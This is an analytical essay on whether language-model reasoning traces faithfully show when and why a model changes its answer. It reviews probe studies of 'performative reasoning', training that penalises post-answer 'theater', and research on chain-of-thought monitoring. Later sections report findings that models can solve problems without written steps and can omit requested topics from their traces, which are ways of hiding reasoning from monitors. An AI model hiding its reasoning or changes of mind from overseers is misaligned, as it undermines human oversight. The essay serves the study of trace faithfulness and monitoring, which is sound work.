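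In one MMLU trace, DeepSeek-R1 is asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe assigns option B a probability above 90% before the model has written anything. The model then writes that it needs to recall the term and goes through all four options three times, while that probability stays the same. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

A reasoning trace can keep comparing options after the model has largely settled on an answer. The evidence doesn't establish that this is pretence. A person who is 90% sure of an answer may sensibly go through the options again without misleading anyone. The trace becomes misleading if a reader takes the repeated comparison as a sign that the answer was still open.

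### When "wait" marks a real change

In another of their examples, the text and the internal states change together. The question is what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe's first prediction is the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rises to 90% as the model works through the options. At step 38, the model considers the difference between the two versions and corrects itself, and the probe's prediction switches to the new answer at about the same point.

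To see how typical this is, Boppana and colleagues had a language model go through DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces and mark every step that showed backtracking, reconsideration or a sudden realisation. In 215 of the 522 traces, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below 90%. The marked steps made up 2.0% of all steps in these traces and 4.5% in the rest.

A written turn is therefore some evidence that the model was uncertain about the question. The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* makes the stronger claim that turns occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts, but the step counts don't support it. If the traces in both groups were equally long, about a quarter of the turns would come from the confident group, in which the probe never wavered. Traces outside that group didn't necessarily contain a large shift either.

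The evidence on timing is weaker still. Boppana and colleagues looked for changes of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's confidence and checked whether the model reconsidered in writing within ten steps. DeepSeek-R1 did so about twice as often after such a change as otherwise in its MMLU traces, but not in its GPQA traces. In GPT-OSS-120B, the written reconsiderations tended to come before the changes in the probe's confidence, and using different window sizes and thresholds altered the results substantially.

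A reader can't tell when a model revised its answer from where "wait" appears in the trace. The word may come before or after the internal change, or be unrelated to it. Consistent with this, Scalena and colleagues found expressions of doubt after the commitment boundary. They think such text depends mainly on the model family, while Boppana and colleagues stress the difficulty of the task.

### Training models to stop earlier

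If text written after the answer has settled is misleading, developers could train models to write less of it. Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, did this with R1-Distill models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They forced an answer after each step and labelled every step after the first correct answer as "theater". For a trace of T steps whose forced answer first becomes correct at step c, the share of theater is

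(T − c) / (T − 1)

They trained a probe to recognise such steps from the internal states of a frozen copy of the model. During reinforcement learning, an attempt whose probe score was too high earned no reward, even if its answer was right.

The method reduced theater by 11% to 100%, depending on the task, but the 100% is a drop from 3 flagged traces to none among 500 arithmetic problems. The result on programming problems is more convincing, since flagged traces fell from 35 to 10 out of 131. GPT-4.1, used as a separate judge without access to the probe's scores, rated 73 of 100 programming traces as faithful after this training, compared with 49 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Penalising length alone made the traces shorter but increased the share flagged as theater.

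The effect on accuracy is uncertain. Parekh and Goyal report that the best score on the programming problems during training rose from 30% to 37%. In the final test, where each model always chose the most likely next token, the trained model solved 24 problems and the ordinary one solved 28. On so few problems, a difference of four could easily be due to chance.

The definition of theater is a bigger concern. It has the same flaw as the count of redundant tokens in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, because it includes any later text in which the model loses the right answer and then finds it again. Training on such labels could discourage the text in which a model recovers, along with checks that only occasionally catch a mistake.

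Even complete success would make traces more faithful in only one sense, which Parekh and Goyal call temporal faithfulness. A trace is temporally faithful if the model stops writing once its answer is recoverable. They distinguish this from logical faithfulness, where the written steps entail the answer, and causal faithfulness, where those steps caused the computation. They note that a short proof can be temporally faithful but invalid, and that a valid proof can continue long after the answer has settled.

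### Monitoring traces for revisions

Whether traces can be trusted also matters to people who want to supervise AI systems by reading them. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue for this approach in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), because when systems reason in human language, a monitor can search their traces for an intention to misbehave. They acknowledge that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that the ability to monitor traces may be fragile, so they ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

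The evidence about revisions doesn't defeat this case, because a monitor looking for a harmful plan can succeed if the plan appears anywhere in the text. A reader who wants to learn from a trace when and why a model changed its answer also needs the order of events and the stated reasons to be correct.

Defenders of monitoring also reply that unfaithful traces come mostly from tasks the model can do without writing out its reasoning. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Scott Emmons and colleagues, 2025) argues that if a problem is too hard to solve without writing, the intermediate results have to appear in the text, where a monitor can read them. DeepSeek-R1's traces on GPQA fit this argument, as does the finding that planted errors propagate more on harder tasks.

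But a model that depends on its written reasoning is also more easily misled by it. Jia and Mu object that on hard tasks a wrong step spreads before any monitor can intervene, but a monitor that reads each step as the model writes it could stop the model before it answers. The more serious limit is that the text can be necessary without being complete. A model may have to write down 40 / 0.8 to get to $50 and still leave out that it was earlier more likely to answer $48, or why that changed.

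The reply also covers fewer tasks as models improve. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

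凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, describes a test in which models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes. A model with this ability could try an approach, reject it and adopt another without any of this appearing in the text. But the test didn't measure how much the model leaves out when it is allowed to write.

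In the other test, researchers explicitly told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. Still, a model that can leave out a topic on request could presumably also leave out a change of mind.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines the same two abilities, and OpenAI expects both to make traces harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. Models that predict text better before any reasoning training also reason better without a trace, and some architecture changes also improve reasoning without one. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what appears in its trace. OpenAI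 calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. If the trend continues, older findings that a model's answer depended on its written steps may not hold for newer models on the same problems.

### Four patterns in a trace

Experiments on the trace, such as cutting it, editing it or sampling new continuations, can resolve some of these uncertainties. The table shows how these experiments apply to four patterns a reader is likely to see. All of the experiments require access to the model, and those that insert text into its reasoning usually require an open model.

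| Pattern in the trace | What it supports | What it doesn't support | A test that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open correction: the model names an error and replaces it | The written solution now contains a repair that a reader can check, and the model was probably uncertain about the question | That the answer changed at this sentence, or for the stated reason | Force an answer just before and just after the correction. Then cut the trace before it and see how often new continuations still reach the corrected answer |
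| Doubt with no change: "wait", a recheck, the same answer | Weak evidence that the model was uncertain at some point | That the answer was still open, or that the check was useless | Force an answer before the doubt to see whether it had already settled. Plant an error there to see whether the check would catch it |
| Uncorrected error with a right answer | The final answer doesn't follow from the trace as written | That the model detected the error, since it may have redone the calculation or remembered the answer | Repeat the test on a new problem with different numbers. Remove the question and also the numbers that the trace restates |
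| Smooth wrong argument: no doubt, no visible break, an invalid step | The argument gives no reason to accept the answer, even if the answer is right | That the argument produced the answer, or that the model couldn't recognise the flaw | Force an answer before the argument begins. Ask the question in reverse, and ask about the doubtful step in a separate session |
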